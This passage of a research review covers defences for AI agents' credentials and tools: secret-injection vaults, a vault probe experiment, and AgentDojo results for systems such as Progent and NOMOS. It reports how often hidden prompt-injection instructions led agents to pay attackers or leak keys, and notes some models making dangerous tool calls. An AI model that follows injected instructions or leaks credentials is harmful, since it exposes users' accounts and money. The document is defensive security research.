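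The same draft reports a weakness in how token exchange records delegation. A token can name both the user and the program acting for that user, which helps a service distinguish an agent's requests from the user's. Under certain conditions, however, a compromised intermediary service can obtain a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened, so an investigator can't treat the token as proof of who authorised whom.

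*AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026) relies on OAuth for delegation. API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* describes the proposal as combining existing standards to treat an agent like any other running program and give it short-lived credentials tied to its identity. According to *AI Agent Authentication Authorization Deep Dive*, an early version of the proposal called permanent API keys an anti-pattern and treated expiry as an alternative to cancelling credentials.

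The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on adapting existing standards such as OAuth, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST has since published a summary of them and is still taking comments.

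## What have tests measured, in security and in lost usefulness?

Few people have tested secret injection directly. The most detailed test is by Kenney and colleagues, who ran two experiments on their own company's vault on 27 September 2026. They tested whether code in the agent's sandbox could find the secret or get the vault to send it to the wrong host.

### Sixteen probes of one vault

The vault keeps a record for each service, called a connector, which contains the service's address, the secret and the header that carries the secret. Code in the sandbox names a connector, and the vault adds the secret after the request leaves the sandbox. One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other used one for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Both were black-box tests. The researchers worked only from inside the sandbox and didn't examine the vault's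 code. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance.

If the sandbox had no network connection, no secret could reach an outside host and the vault would seem to pass. The researchers therefore included a request that had to succeed as a positive control. The code requested the logged-in user's identity from GitHub without sending a credential, and GitHub returned it. For negative controls, they contacted three public echo services and OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered. The echo services received no authorization header from the vault, and OpenAI rejected the calls because they had no credential.

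Other probes searched the sandbox for secrets. The researchers found none in its 20 environment variables, in 12 places where programs usually keep credentials, or in a request that the code had prepared but not yet sent. Two cloud metadata services didn't respond within six seconds. All 16 probes gave the expected security result.

The FRED connector didn't work, though. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the connector had the vault put it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. The failure still weakens half of the evidence, because only the GitHub experiment showed the vault adding a credential that worked. The FRED experiment's clean results lack a successful positive control.

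Sixteen hand-picked probes can't establish a failure rate, and a search for known token formats can miss secrets in other formats. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding, OAuth renewal, MCP sessions, browser tools, heavy simultaneous use or an approved service that turns hostile. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts stored secrets, separates customers, keeps its logs or controls its administrators.

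Their ratings of eight threats, which are their own judgments on a scale up to 25, cover more ground than the experiments did.

| Threat | Before | After | Did the experiments probe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | No |
| Secret sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Secret found in the running sandbox | 20 | 4 | Yes |
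| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 | No |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | No |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 | No |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 | One case, by accident |

The experiments support the low scores for the two threats they tested. No measurement supports the drop from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, because none of the experiments included an attempt to mislead an agent. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established injection benchmark on an agent that uses the vault.

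### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The security plan includes a credential sidecar, a helper container beside each agent's container that injects keys into the agent's requests.

On 11 March 2026, another AI agent with access to all nine machines audited them and found four serious problems. One machine had 12 API keys in a file that the command line loads at startup, including a GitHub token and credentials for AWS's model service. Another exposed an AWS key in the same way. On two machines, every local user could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials. The audit agent fixed all four that day. Less serious problems, such as tokens in scattered project files, remained open on two machines. The other six machines had only minor problems or none.

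The keys may still be unsafe after being removed from the startup files, because the audit agent saved backups of those files and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys.

The audit also provides no evidence of how well the sidecar works. Maiti describes the sidecar in the abstract as part of a deployed architecture, but the table of hardening stages lists it under the design to which the company was still migrating. In the latest stage in use, the agents' credentials were in ordinary files that only the owner could read. Maiti also claims that the full design addresses nine of eleven attack patterns from a published study of OpenClaw agents, but this claim is based on matching defences to attacks on paper, without repeating the attacks.

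Even with the sidecar in place, this account would have no comparison group. It can show that a real company had left keys readable and that someone could remove them within a day. To show that the changes prevented leaks, Maiti would have needed similar agents without the changes, or at least a count of leaks or successful attacks before and after. With nine agents and a few weeks between stages, both counts might well have been zero.

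### Restricting tools on AgentDojo

The evidence on restricting what an agent may do is much better. Most of it comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email, calendar and files. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an instruction hidden in something the agent will read. Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

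*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent to the tools and argument values that a task needs. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules, such as one that lets the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. An ordinary program then checks every call against the rules. The model can revise the rules as the agent learns more, and a logic solver determines whether a revision would allow anything new. Such expansions can require approval.

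With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would see far fewer requests than if every write needed approval.

Task completion fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. But Progent did worse when they ran it themselves on the banking tasks, with the smaller open model Gemma 4 26B as both agent and rule writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, while task completion fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues developed a competing system and had access only to the automatic version of Progent, but their explanation is convincing. Most of the successful attacks came in tasks such as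 "pay the bill, like last month", in which the user never named the recipient, so a rule based on the request couldn't specify one.

A simpler defence uses a model to pick the tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates this filter's results from AgentDojo's published runs with GPT-4o. On 76 tasks, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without the filter. With Gemma on the banking tasks, Yu and colleagues found that 11.8% of attacks succeeded against the same kind of filter, and that it lowered task completion by 21 percentage points because it removed tools the agent needed.

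Systems that track data tend to reduce usefulness more. CaMeL, which records where each value came from, completed 77% of tasks in its main comparison, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Yu and colleagues, who quote these figures, add that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model.

*SPA* (2026) separates the effect of data tracking from that of a plan fixed in advance. With the plan alone, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 53% of tasks. Adding data tracking stopped those four attacks but reduced completion to 29%. About half of all runs stopped at the data-tracking check, typically because the agent tried to pass data it had read to a more trusted tool.

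The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a GPT-4o agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one data policy and 33.2% under another enforced by the same software, compared with 83.7% under AgentDojo's tool filter.

### Why the cost ranges from 5 to 76 points

NOMOS, the system from Yu and colleagues, is closer to reviewed templates because its rules don't change with the task. A language model turns a written policy into rules once, a checking program removes defective ones, and the remaining three or four rules per setting apply to every call. For banking, one rule allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who appear in the account's history. The table shows the results with Gemma.

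| Setting | Attack success without rules | With rules | Ordinary tasks completed without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The loss of usefulness depends mostly on whether the user names the target of each action. A user who asks the agent to pay a particular person has named the recipient. In the Slack tasks, users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link that it found by reading. An injected instruction would also have the agent act on something it found by reading, so the rule can't distinguish the two and blocks both.

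Banking and travel have only 16 and 20 user tasks, so their losses are uncertain and may be zero. The losses for Slack and the office are too large to be chance.

Injected instructions can also affect what an agent does even when no attack succeeds. In 8 of the 288 banking tests with the rules on, the injection caused the agent to pay someone already in the account's history. The user hadn't asked for these payments, but AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker.

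Restrictions can also help an agent finish its task. On another benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, NOMOS enforced rules such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. The share of changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and task completion rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The rise in completion could be chance, but the improvement was clearer when the agent had to succeed at the same task two to four times. A forbidden change usually ruins the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. In a similar test set in a shop, completion barely changed.

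### Results with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks better. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the banking tasks, with 20 pairings of a user task and an attack per condition. When the models had no defence, none of the attacks succeeded.

Kodathala then added a gateway that allowed payments only to a fixed list of known recipients. It blocked seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf, but it did not measurably reduce attack success for these models and this attack. Ordinary task completion fell from 100% to 80% for both models. The test was so small that one legitimate payment to a new recipient accounted for the whole drop.

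That result doesn't make restrictions unnecessary, because AgentDojo's standard attack is public and developers can train against it, while a real attacker can keep trying new wording. In a separate test, Kodathala found that Fable 5 refused every dangerous request, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made the dangerous call at least once in four of the eight scenarios. The gateway blocked all of these calls, but only because its policy denied those tools to the person asking.

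*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests how well an enforced policy stops attacks when the model doesn't resist them. The test inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had obeyed completely. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded. In four of the 18, the policy had no entry for the combination of actions involved. A reviewer who approves templates one at a time can leave the same kind of gap.

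### What carries over to fixed templates

AgentDojo's undefended agent already works much like an agent with templates. It calls prewritten tools such as send_money and fills in parameters such as the recipient, but it can't write its own web requests and doesn't handle a credential for the bank. Attackers still succeeded in 46.5% of the banking tests with Gemma. Templates with unrestricted parameters should therefore produce results closer to the undefended figures than to the protected ones.

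The improvements came from narrowing the agent's choices further. Template authors can do that by fixing a recipient or repository, and operators can give each agent only the templates its job needs. The results for such restrictions are a reasonable guide to what templates can achieve, but templates may block more legitimate work. Progent writes new rules for each task, and NOMOS accepts any recipient the user names in the conversation. A template with a fixed list of recipients can't adapt in either way, so it refuses a new recipient even when the user has clearly asked for the payment, as Kodathala's gateway did.

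When users name the targets in advance, a loss of about 3 to 10 percentage points seems a fair estimate, with some chance of no loss. Losses of 20 points or more are likely when the agent must act on what it finds, as in handling messages, and the Slack result shows that restrictions can make an agent nearly useless. These estimates are based on at most a few hundred simulated tasks and on rules that differ from templates in several ways.

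These results also leave out the usefulness lost when an agent needs to make a request that nobody wrote a template for. AgentDojo provides a tool for everything its users ask, so it doesn't measure this loss. In a real company, this loss could be larger than all the others, and it would depend on how well the template authors predicted the agent's work.

The NOMOS tests show another risk of generated templates: a rule can look correct but never block anything. In some early rule sets, a rule meant to block unknown recipients looked for a parameter called "recipient" in tools that had no such parameter, and 14.3% of the Slack attacks succeeded through those gaps. A developer can catch this fault by checking that each rule refuses at least one call it should refuse.

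### How much time the checks add

Checking a call against fixed rules takes almost no time. NOMOS took about 3 microseconds per decision on average, and Kodathala's gateway took at most 30 microseconds. The model calls in Kodathala's test took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

Adding the secret and sending the request takes longer, but still not long enough for a user to notice. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) timed an access layer that sends requests on the agent's behalf. The median web request to a server on the same machine took 0.31 milliseconds through the access layer and 0.16 milliseconds without it. The layer added about 0.2 milliseconds to a remote SSH command that otherwise took 7.5 milliseconds. CapSeal creates the request itself, so these figures don't include the time a placeholder proxy needs to open a second encrypted connection.

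Checks that use another language model are much slower than fixed rules. Yu and colleagues built one that reads the whole conversation before every change. The average airline task took 37.1 seconds with it, compared with 21.3 seconds under fixed rules. Human approval can take far longer, but none of these tests timed it.

### The missing experiment

CapSeal also comes closest to testing injection and templates together. The agent asks for permission to make one kind of request, such as a POST to a particular address with a body of a specified form. The access layer checks the request against those limits and adds the key. SSH commands must also fit an approved template.

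Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups in which the agent held the secrets. Scripts sent fixed prompts asking the agent to reveal a key, use a key outside its permitted scope or do an ordinary task. The web API key leaked in every trial without CapSeal and in none with it. The SSH key did not leak in any set-up.

The test did not show whether restricting requests improves security, because no set-up made a request outside its permitted scope, even without CapSeal. Every set-up also completed every ordinary task, so the test found no loss of usefulness. But each protocol had only one simple ordinary task, on a local server, and the attacks were scripted prompts rather than instructions hidden in material an agent reads during longer work.

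There seems to be no published benchmark that runs a current agent through both secret injection and reviewed templates and measures leaks, misuse and completed tasks. Such an experiment would need at least four versions of the same agent:

| | Agent writes its own requests | Agent uses only templates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can read the credential | Ordinary set-up | Templates without injection |
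| Access layer adds the credential | Injection alone | Both |

Each version should do the same tasks on test accounts at real services, with and without hidden instructions. Each task should be repeated several times because agents don't behave the same way on every run. In the two template versions, the researchers could also compare loose parameters with tightly restricted ones. They should count stolen credentials, harmful approved requests and leaked private data separately, since secret injection should mainly reduce credential theft, while templates should mainly reduce the other two. They would also have to count only actions that happened, whereas AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even when a defence blocked the agent's call.

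Researchers should give the template writers only a description of the agent's job, as a company would, without showing them the test tasks beforehand. They should also record how many hours the templates take to write and review. The share of tasks that fail for lack of a template would then measure a loss of usefulness that no existing benchmark covers.
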